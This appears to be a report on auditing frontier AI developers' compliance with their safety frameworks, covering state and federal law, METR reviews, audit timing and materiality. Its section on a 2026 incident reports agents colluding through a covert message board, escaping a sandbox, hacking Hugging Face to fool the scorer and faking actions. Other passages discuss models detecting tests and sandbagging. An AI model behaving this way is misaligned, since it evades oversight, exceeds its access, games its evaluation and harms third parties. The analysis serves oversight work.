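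The Act protects employees who take their concerns to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not include the auditor among these recipients. It also protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which would leave out most contractors. A developer could fix both problems by naming the auditor as a recipient in its own policy and extending the protection to everyone who works for it.

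Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, with a choice of recipients, and gives the board quarterly updates. It also promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. An auditor could privately ask some of those employees whether the public version fairly represented the full report.

These methods would catch carelessness and clumsy forgery, but a company that planned its deception across many systems could still defeat them. This is why the higher AI Assurance Levels call for continuous monitoring.

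### Reviews completed so far

No frontier developer appears to have published a completed outside review of whether it followed its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", and credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. But Anthropic's public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which runs to 26 May 2026, lists no completed outside review of its compliance. Anthropic may have commissioned one privately, since it does not commit in the policy to publishing the result.

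METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest public examples, though they test the company's reasoning about risk and not its compliance. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's report argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work in ways that lead to a catastrophe was very low, but not negligible. In March 2026, METR examined a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

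METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, wrote in a review published in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and it kept that view in an updated version. This is encouraging evidence that an outsider with confidential access can publicly disagree with a developer.

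METR's review covered the argument about automated research but not the filters on the contractors' platforms, which had been off for months. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. Unlike a compliance auditor, a reviewer of the company's reasoning had no particular reason to count the traffic that bypassed the filters.

Anthropic also had a model review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes to produce a review, which called the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an incident the model considered important. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.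 Auditors could use models this way to read far more than a human team can, but a developer's own model is not an independent reviewer.

Outside certifiers have checked some of Anthropic's management systems, and the company lists certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI responsibly, among its voluntary commitments. That certificate covers Anthropic's management system, not the promises in its safety framework. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to order an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

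## Following the process and judging the risk

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it assessed whether the company's reasoning about danger was sound, which a compliance auditor doesn't do. People who favour outside audits disagree most about whether the law should require this kind of assessment and whether a private firm can do it well.

### A developer that keeps every promise

Suppose a developer called Marlow publishes a precise framework. Staff will test every model before release for its ability to hack and to help with biological weapons, an executive will sign off on the results, and any model over a threshold will get a misuse filter. An auditor reviews the 2028 records, finds that staff ran every test on time and that an executive signed off before every release, and issues a clean opinion. That opinion is accurate, but Marlow's models could still be dangerous.

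The biological threshold may be too high. Marlow requires a filter only if novices using the model complete 80% of a laboratory protocol. Novices complete 20% with a search engine and 65% with the model, more than three times as much, and Marlow releases the model without a filter, as its framework allows.

The hacking test may be too weak. Marlow's testers give the model one attempt at each of 100 tasks, and it solves 30, well below the threshold of 50. An attacker can run the model on the same task many times. With 20 attempts per task and better tools, it might solve 70.

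The framework may also leave out a threat. Marlow's promises cover only released models, but its engineers use each new model for months before release to write code on the company's own servers. Nobody checks what the model could do there, because no rule requires it.

A compliance auditor could object that a framework is too incomplete to serve as criteria if it ignores internal use. Marlow could reply that it hired the auditor to apply the framework, not to write a better one.

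### How the FRONTIER Act divides the work

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the two jobs to different firms. The annual auditor would report whether a large developer "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. At very large developers, an independent verification organization (IVO) would also judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO's work would cover internal use as well as released models, so an IVO at Marlow would have to consider all three problems.

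The auditor would report once a year to the developer, which would publish a redacted copy. The IVO would report at least every six months and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. Developers could restrict both firms for security reasons, but the restrictions on an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored. The IVO would also have to describe any material limits in its report.

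After each report, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommended fixes. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not clearly oblige the developer to adopt the fixes; regulations would set out when corrective action is mandatory. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

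The two roles partly overlap because the IVO would also report on whether the developer followed its framework, so the largest companies would get two opinions on the same question. That is wasteful, but a disagreement would show the government that at least one reviewer had done poor work.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO's benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

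Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year, and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of that catastrophe is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes a cost-benefit test, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened, and the estimate of benefits, which would probably come from the developer, could be just as far off.

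The test would have odd results even if the numbers were right. A more useful model would be allowed more risk. A model whose benefits already outweighed its expected harm would also pass without a $5 million filter that could halve the risk, because the IVO recommends only the fixes "necessary to achieve" acceptable levels. British workplace safety law handles this better, since it requires further precautions where they are reasonably practicable.

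The test also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. A patient who takes a risky drug usually stands to gain from it, but the victims of an engineered pandemic may never have used the model that helped cause it. The bill gives no baseline for measuring benefits. If ten rivals already sell similar models, an eleventh adds little, but an IVO could credit it with the full value of such models.

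The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks, but it is a public authority and has trial results from patients. An IVO would be a private firm deciding how many expected deaths a productivity gain is worth.

An IVO could still reach useful conclusions without the full calculation. It could find that Marlow's hacking test is too weak, or that a filter misses a third of dangerous requests. The bill tells the under secretary of commerce for AI security to set minimum requirements for assessments. If those included, say, a maximum failure rate for biological filters, the government would make the value judgment and the IVO would measure the failure rate. Private assessors could probably apply that version of the test consistently, but probably not the test as written.

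### The case for auditing only the process

Auditors who read the same release log should agree on whether an executive signed before the release, but experts may disagree about whether a risk is low even after reading the same risk assessment. When METR disputed Anthropic's view of the risk from automated research, most readers had no way to tell who was right.

Liability is another reason. Others can identify an auditor's mistake in reading a log, but an assessor who called a risk acceptable could be sued after any disaster, even if the judgment was reasonable at the time. Firms might then refuse the work, unless the law protected them as the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs.

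Opponents of adequacy assessments also worry that they could become a hidden form of licensing. If insurers and large customers refused to deal with a developer after a bad assessment, the private firm that wrote it would in effect decide which models reach the market, with no hearing or right of appeal. The bill reduces this danger by leaving emergency orders to the Secretary, but some danger remains because the developer would have to publish a summary of the IVO's findings.

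Developers also know the technology best, and if lawmakers set a definition of adequate safeguards now, it could soon be out of date. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. But the approach they describe includes verifying whether the practices are effective, which already goes further than a compliance audit.

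These are good reasons to keep the two judgments in separate opinions. They are weaker reasons for having nobody judge adequacy at all.

### The case against stopping there

Few people who read that Marlow "complied in all material respects" will ask whether 80% was a sensible threshold. Certifiers approved the quality system of the French company PIP while it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. An auditor can warn readers about what the opinion leaves out, but a developer's press release may omit the warning.

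Marlow also wrote the standard it met. Federal minimum requirements for frameworks would help with threats that officials already know about, but less with new ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors both verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Auditors could choose their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. If other developers gave their models 20 attempts at each hacking task, an auditor could fault Marlow for giving its model only one, without having to put a value on the model's benefits. Comparing companies works less well for thresholds, on which they agree much less, and it fails if the whole industry overlooks the same threat.

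### How financial auditors judge the future

Accountants already sign opinions that depend on predictions. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans won't be repaid, and its auditor has to decide whether the estimate is reasonable. The auditor can test the bank's method, data and assumptions, make its own estimate to compare, or look at which borrowers stopped paying after the end of the year.

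Auditors must also consider whether a company is a *going concern*, meaning that it can stay in business. Under American standards, an auditor who has substantial doubt that a company will survive for up to a year after the date of its accounts must add a warning to the audit report. Under these standards, auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, so a bankruptcy without a warning does not in itself prove a bad audit.

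The warnings have a mixed record. Research on American companies has generally found that 40% to 50% of those that file for bankruptcy had no warning in their last audit report. Most warnings are also false alarms, in that 80% to 90% of the companies that receive one do not fail in the following year. The warnings are still informative, because a failure rate of 10% to 20% is far higher than the rate for public companies in general. Some of the surviving companies may also have avoided failure because the warning pushed managers to raise money or cut costs.

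Financial auditors get these results under easier conditions than an AI assessor would face. They can compare a company's cash with the debts falling due, look only a year ahead, and learn from decades of bankruptcies. An AI assessor has no past AI catastrophes to learn from and may have to consider harms several years away. A verdict of "acceptable risk" would probably be less accurate than a going-concern warning, and its accuracy would be much harder to check.

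The method for estimates is the more promising one to borrow. A developer would write down its own judgment of the risk, with the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the auditor would test whether the evidence supports the judgment. METR did roughly this for Anthropic. OpenAI already promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A compliance auditor could confirm that the document exists, and an auditor with technical expertise could also examine whether those conditions have already occurred, which is a narrower question than whether the model should be on the market.

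### When a model suspects a test

Any judgment about risk relies partly on how a model behaves in tests. If the model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than it otherwise would or hide what it can do, so even accurate test records can be misleading.

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work. A test catches such a model 90% of the time, and a harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the assessor can lower the estimate to about 1%. Now suppose a saboteur would recognise the test and behave well 80% of the time. The test would then catch it only 18% of the time, and a pass would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

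The same problem barely affects a compliance audit. If Marlow promised to run the test before release, the auditor can confirm that it did, whatever the model suspected. An adequacy assessor needs other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in ordinary work, or its written reasoning. A model might learn to leave its suspicions out of its written reasoning, though. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that if a model underperforms on purpose, the company will find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound for the model's ability. An assessor could check whether that bound was cautious enough.

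### What OpenAI had promised before July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) for any model that reached "High" cyber capability and was in "large-scale internal deployment". Tens of thousands of agents is certainly large-scale, but OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. It could also repeat its argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, that these safeguards are necessary only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Testers following the framework are supposed to use a version of the model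 that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so turning off some of the safeguards was part of the process.

The Frontier Governance Framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", where there is a risk of a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's own advisory group decides doubtful cases under the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, the blog ailabwatch praised that framework for including misalignment during internal use, but called the planned safeguards against it inadequate. The blog based that judgment on the public text alone.

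OpenAI had warnings weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in May on an internal server that supplied software packages. In late May, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

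OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused the monitors on the uses it considered riskiest. Extending them takes computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work they monitor. OpenAI also wrote that it now needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

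### What METR investigated

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the group find ways to cheat.

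The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop a model that is trying to deceive the scorer.

The researchers first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, about 1,300 in all, and they substantially revised their report. The transcripts were too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found no sign that the model lied, but could not rule it out. At least 7% of the transcripts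 contained actions that the agents had faked, though all the fakes they found were small tests.

The researchers used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the research would cover and could redact confidential information. The researchers say that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

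METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. An adequacy assessor would have started with the safeguards, and a compliance auditor would have looked at how staff handled the alerts. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's investigation was valuable, but it was neither an adequacy assessment nor a compliance audit.

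### What each review would have caught

| Problem | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitors were off during the tests | Probably no finding, because no clear promise covered them | Probably a finding, because the IVO must examine monitoring of internal use |
| Staff let the run continue after the 27 June alert | Testable against the company's incident response plan | Testable, including whether the plan itself was good enough |
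| The package server had unknown security flaws | No finding | Probably missed, though an assessor might have criticised connecting the server to the internet |
| Agents kept trying to cheat on impossible tasks | No finding | Possibly caught from training records, which OpenAI itself examined closely only afterwards |
| Staff knew of more incidents than the public did | Testable if the company had promised to disclose them | Relevant to whether the company learns from its failures |

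The second row provides the best argument for a compliance audit. OpenAI's governance framework describes an incident response plan with procedures for assessing severity and notifying the right teams. An auditor could read the confidential plan and ask who classified the June alert, and whether that person told everyone the plan required. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand the significance of the message board. An auditor who found that failure in May's records might have prompted a stronger response in June, while an audit the following year would only have explained the failure.

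The last row depends on a disputed fact. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. An auditor with the company's incident log could settle the number quickly. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

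OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, so it would need an IVO. The IVO would have had a good chance of noticing the missing monitors by comparing a list of the company's test and training runs with a list of the monitored runs. That is easy to say after the incident, but in June OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the isolated environment for such runs, and believed it worked.

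Even an IVO that noticed the gap might not have called the risk unacceptable. The break-in was far smaller than the catastrophes the bill covers. In June, a cautious assessor might have put the chance of a catastrophe from a test environment close to zero and the benefits of the research in the billions. Under the bill's adequacy test, an IVO could therefore have accepted the weakness that mattered most.

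Other parts of the bill might have worked better. It defines a critical safety incident to include loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. If OpenAI's research model was large enough to be covered, the company would have had to report the incident to the government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of the model. The under secretary could then have ordered an extra assessment before the next scheduled one. The alert on 27 June would have led to this only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the incident as a loss of control, and at the time they did not think it was serious enough to stop the run.

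## Keeping an annual opinion current between model releases

An auditor who examined OpenAI's conduct over calendar 2026 would probably publish in spring 2027, about nine months after the Hugging Face break-in. The delay matters because Anthropic and OpenAI now release a new model about once a month.

### How many models a year

Between 5 December 2025 and 5 December 2026, Anthropic launched 16 models on 13 days. Anthropic's *Release notes* give 11 of the dates, from Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February to Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* notes add the April release of Claude Mythos Preview to invited users for defensive security work. The software-tracking site endoflife.date adds Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Two of the September launches came six days apart.

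The counts for OpenAI and Google are minimums and leave out specialised models, such as image generators. OpenAI's year runs from GPT-5.2, which its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covered on 11 December, to two GPT-6.2 models that reached developers on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Google's changelog lists three models up to March, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* add a fourth in May. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* shows that Gemini 4 models were in use by 3 December.

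| Developer | Models in 12 months | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16 | Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5; Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| OpenAI | At least 11 | GPT-5.2; GPT-5.3-Codex and Instant; GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra; GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Terra; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Google | At least 5 | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash; the Gemini 4 series, counted once |

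These numbers probably overstate what an Illinois audit must cover, because some of the models, perhaps most, fall below the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They also understate how often the products change. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two October updates that cover GPT-6 Luna, and neither changed the model's name. In March, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, less than four months after launching it, and redirected requests under that name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. An annual report on the older model would have appeared after it was no longer available.

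Other models last longer. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.1 available to developers for exactly a year, so a late report can still be useful to customers who have not upgraded.

### A calendar for 2028

Suppose a developer releases one model on the 15th of every month. Its auditor finishes the audit of calendar 2028 at the end of March 2029. The developer then takes the full 30 days that Illinois allows and publishes the report on 30 April.

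| Model released | Age when the report appears | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2028 | 15.5 months | 15 |
| 15 June 2028 | 10.5 months | 10 |
| 15 December 2028 | 4.5 months | 4 |
| Average of all 12 | 10 months | 9.5 |

The report omits the developer's four newest models, which most customers probably use by then. Just before the next report appears in April 2030, 16 models are missing from the latest report, and the newest model it covers is more than 16 months old. The example is close to Anthropic's real schedule. If an auditor published its report for 2026 on 30 April 2027, Anthropic's 13 launches so far would be ten months old on average.

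When an audit report is published, the average age of its evidence is half the audit period, plus the time for the audit work, plus the time to publish. For a yearly audit with three months of work and one month to publish, that is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 months. Auditing every six months would cut the average only to seven months, because each report would still take four months to produce, and the fee could be up to twice as high. An auditor who did most of the testing during the year and needed only one month of work at the end could cut the average for a yearly report to eight months.

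### Opinions on a period and on the release process

In a SOC 2 security examination, a Type I report gives an opinion on whether a company's controls were soundly designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A safety audit needs a Type II report, which costs more because it requires tests covering the whole period. But a report on a period ending 31 December gives no assurance about a model released in January.

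An auditor can partly avoid this problem by giving an opinion on the release process instead of on each model. If the same process produces next month's model, the opinion is still somewhat relevant to it. But the developer's record alone is weak evidence. If all 13 releases in a year followed the rules, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the process fails less than about 21% of the time.

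The design of the process is better evidence. If the release system automatically rejects any model file that the evaluators did not test, the auditor can reasonably expect that check to work in January unless somebody changes it. But a sound process can still miss a new danger. If the January model is the first that can run a cyberattack without help, the process may not test for that ability.

### Reviews after a release or an incident

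The developer could also call the auditor back after important events. Brundage and colleagues want these reviews to cover training runs, releases and incidents, and to check whether the company applied its controls and made sound decisions about risk.

At an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 per light audit, a review on each of Anthropic's 13 launch days would cost between $3.9 million and $7.8 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but each review takes at least a few weeks, so the reviews would overlap, and there are few qualified auditors. Reviewing only what had changed since the last audit would be much cheaper. For a smaller, cheaper version of an audited model, the auditor might only need to confirm the test results and the filter settings.

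Someone has to decide which changes need a review, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its responses more measured in tone, which sounds too minor to need one. But a developer that decided alone could call a larger change minor too. The auditor could guard against that by getting a list of every change and checking some of those the developer called minor.

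Incidents can be easier to recognise. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access to both on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. An auditor working to a December year-end would first examine those decisions in early 2027. An auditor called in when access was suspended could have checked, before Anthropic restored access, whether the company was following its own procedures.

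### Interim letters

Companies with SOC 2 reports often give customers a "bridge letter" to cover the months since the report period ended. Management writes the letter, which typically covers no more than three months and states that the controls have not materially changed. The auditor doesn't check it, so it is cheap but provides no assurance.

A bridge letter from an AI developer would still have some value if a named executive signed it and it listed each new model, every change to the release process and any serious incident. In Illinois, a misleading letter could also lead to a lawsuit. In the 2028 example, a letter published with the audit report on 30 April could cover the four models released since December.

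The auditor could also review the letter. Financial auditors similarly review American public companies' quarterly accounts, mainly by questioning management and looking for figures that don't make sense. This would give only limited assurance, but it would make it harder for a developer to leave out a failed safeguard.

### Monitoring all year

Software can check some promises every day, such as a promise to run the filter on every route to the model. A monitor that compared the number of requests answered with the number the filter checked could have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms within days instead of months, if someone had connected those platforms to it.

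Continuous access is expensive and gives outsiders a permanent connection to systems that the developer needs to protect. If the auditor's alerts become the company's main way of noticing failures, the auditor is operating one of the controls it is supposed to judge. It would be safer for the developer to run the monitor, and for the auditor to test it and receive a copy of the alerts that the developer's staff cannot edit.

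Monitoring also works better for settings than for a model's behaviour. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce found that frontier models adapted their behaviour to whoever they seemed to be talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but the models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that randomly sampling conversations does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

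Outside evaluators could instead monitor developers all year. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing them inside frontier companies, with about the same access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. An evaluator on site could ask about a release the same day. But Chiodo warns that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce that risk, but each new one would have to learn how the company works.

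### Opinions that expire

An auditor can also write the conditions for relying on an opinion into the opinion itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, its safety settings and the ways people can reach it, then flagging or downgrading the opinion when one of these changes materially. A clause about a misuse filter might read:

> This conclusion applies to the models listed in the annex as long as the filter runs on every access route listed there. It lapses if the developer adds a route without the filter, or if outside testers get past the filter in more than 2% of attempts.

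The conditions for ending an opinion early are hard to set. If any change to a model ended the whole opinion, the opinion would lapse within weeks, and readers would learn to ignore the notices. If only a change that the developer called fundamental ended it, the opinion might never lapse. Separate conditions for each conclusion would help, because a new model would end the conclusion about test results but not the one about who can copy the model weights.

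Someone also has to tell readers when an opinion has lapsed. If a US public company's board concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts because of an error, the company must announce this within four business days. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body run a public tracker of each developer's auditor and recent audit conclusions, and update it when something material changes.

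### What Illinois and the FRONTIER Act provide

The Illinois audit rules don't provide for any of these updates. Between audits, the public and the state have to rely on the developer's own transparency reports and risk summaries. The FRONTIER Act bill has similar gaps for its compliance auditors, because almost all of its provisions for keeping conclusions current concern the IVOs that would assess the largest developers.

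| Remedy | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a period | No period specified | No period specified | Report must state the period covered |
| Audit of the process | Yes, through an assessment of internal controls | Same as Illinois | Yes, as part of governance |
| Review after an event | None | None | If the under secretary orders one, for example after an incident or a substantial modification |
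| Interim report | None | None | At least every six months |
| Monitoring | None | None | Required, with no method specified |
| Expiry | None | None | Supplemental report when an earlier conclusion fails |

The supplemental report is the closest that either text comes to an opinion that expires. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO would have to write one within seven days of deciding that any of three things was true:

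- Its earlier finding that the developer was controlling catastrophic risk well enough is no longer valid.
- The fixes it recommended would no longer be adequate.
- Something the developer told the government in response to an earlier report is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

The IVO would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time. It would have to explain what changed, whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe, and what further fixes are necessary. The developer would have seven days to describe its plans, and the IVO would have another seven to judge them. The developer would then have to send its response and the IVO's opinion to the under secretary within 21 days of receiving the report.

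This provision has two gaps. First, the deadline runs from the IVO's decision, not from the change that prompted it, and the bill's rules on IVOs don't require the developer to tell its IVO about every change. An IVO that did not ask about a new model might not reach a decision for months. Second, the bill requires developers to publish the regular assessment reports but not the supplemental ones. A reassuring report could therefore stay on a developer's website after the government had learned that the report's conclusion no longer held. Congress could fix the second gap by requiring a short public notice, without the sensitive details, whenever an IVO withdraws a conclusion.

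### Reviews and the fear of an approval gate

The worry about hidden licensing also applies to reviews of each release, where the main problem would be delay. If a developer released a model every month and each review took six weeks, it would always be waiting for a review. The wait could delay safety improvements, since a new version often fixes weaknesses in the old one. An auditor whose delay was costing its client millions of dollars a day would also be under heavy pressure to sign.

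Much of what an auditor examines does not change with each model. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing governance, safety culture, release checks, incident response and security once or twice a year, and saving event-triggered reviews for decisions such as releases. A yearly opinion on those matters does not delay releases, and an auditor can start reviewing a release on the day it happens. If the review finds a serious problem, the developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June.

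The case for finishing the review before release is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because the developer cannot take them back. Governance also changes too quickly for a yearly review to keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have both revised their frameworks repeatedly. A change to a developer's framework should probably trigger a review, even without a new model.

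## Writing and reading the audit report

After months of testing, the auditor must report the results to people who will never see the underlying evidence. Illinois lists what the report must contain but does not define the most important terms.

### What the Illinois report must contain

The Illinois General Assembly requires seven items in the audit report. The first is a description of whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, disclosures and audits. The Act does not define the phrase. American lawyers generally use "substantial compliance" to mean meeting a rule's essential purpose despite minor defects. That leaves more room for argument than the accountants' phrase "complied in all material respects". An auditor could define the two phrases as equivalent at the start of the report.

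The second item is a description of any material deviations, with "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale" and recommendations for improvement. The rationale is the developer's reason for breaking the rule, and the auditor may not believe it. If managers blame a deadline for a skipped test, but emails show that they cancelled it after a bad early result, the report should include both the explanation and the emails. Recommendations create a risk of self-review, because an auditor who proposes a particular filter this year will judge it next year. It would be safer to recommend a result, such as a filter on every access route, and let the developer design the fix.

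Third, the auditor must give a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its rules. The auditor can check designation from an organisation chart, but to judge empowerment, they would have to find out what happened on occasions when the responsible executive tried to delay a release.

The other four items concern the audit itself:

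- **Personnel.** The auditor must list everyone involved, but not their qualifications or hours, so a firm could list a biologist who spent one afternoon on the job.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The auditor must describe how it manages conflicts and disclose any that its staff have.
- **Method.** The auditor must explain how it did the work and what kind of information it reviewed. A careful reader would start here, to see which safeguards the auditor tested and which it left out.
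- **Signature.** The lead auditor must sign to certify the results.

Auditors may be more careful when they have to sign reports in their own names. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied British financial audits after lead partners were required to do this. They found signs of better audit quality, including more qualified opinions, but also higher fees.

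Illinois omits a useful requirement from the July 2025 amendments to California's SB 53, which would have made the auditor report every instance where the developer's safety protocol was too unclear to audit (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

### Deciding what is material

To decide how large an error must be to matter, financial auditors often start with a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and then adjust it for factors such as fraud. This works because they can add up errors in dollars. Safety failures have no common unit, and counting them can mislead. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 steps to complete in a year. One files 100 forms late and scores 90%. The other skips one test for biological weapons capability and scores 99.9%, although its failure is probably much more dangerous.

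The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sorted violations in a better way when it drafted penalties for SB 53, by whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A report accidentally filed late fell into the lowest tier, and a knowing violation that endangered people fell into the highest.

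An auditor could adapt these distinctions into a rule and publish it before the year begins:

1. Link each commitment to the catastrophe it should help prevent, and note which other safeguards would catch a failure.
2. Treat a deviation as material if it left a reasonable possibility, the accountants' test for a material weakness, that a dangerous model would be in use without the promised protection.
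3. Treat any deliberate concealment as material, however minor the commitment.
4. Group smaller deviations by cause and judge each group as a whole.

Suppose Marlow, the imaginary developer with the precise framework, releases eight models in 2028. For the May release, staff run the biological test on an early version, train the model for three more weeks and release it without repeating the test. In July they test the released version, and it scores below the threshold. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not need a filter. Skipping the repeat test is still a material deviation, because for two months Marlow does not know whether the model is dangerous and has no other safeguard in place in case it is.

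Marlow also requires managers to file a form within five days of each safety training session, and in 2028 they file 100 forms late. Attendance records show that the sessions took place, and no release depended on the forms. This deviation is not material, and one line in an appendix would cover it. But if 30 of the forms had the signatures of managers who had already left the company, the auditor would have a material finding and a reason to doubt Marlow's other records.

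Good auditors would disagree about some cases. If a misuse filter failed for six hours on one access route, and a full search of the logs found no dangerous requests, one auditor might call the failure immaterial, while another might say Marlow was only lucky. Auditors could also apply the rule so strictly that every developer fails every year, which would make the reports as uninformative as the overall opinions on online platforms in Europe. Noting the backup safeguards in the first step should help prevent this.

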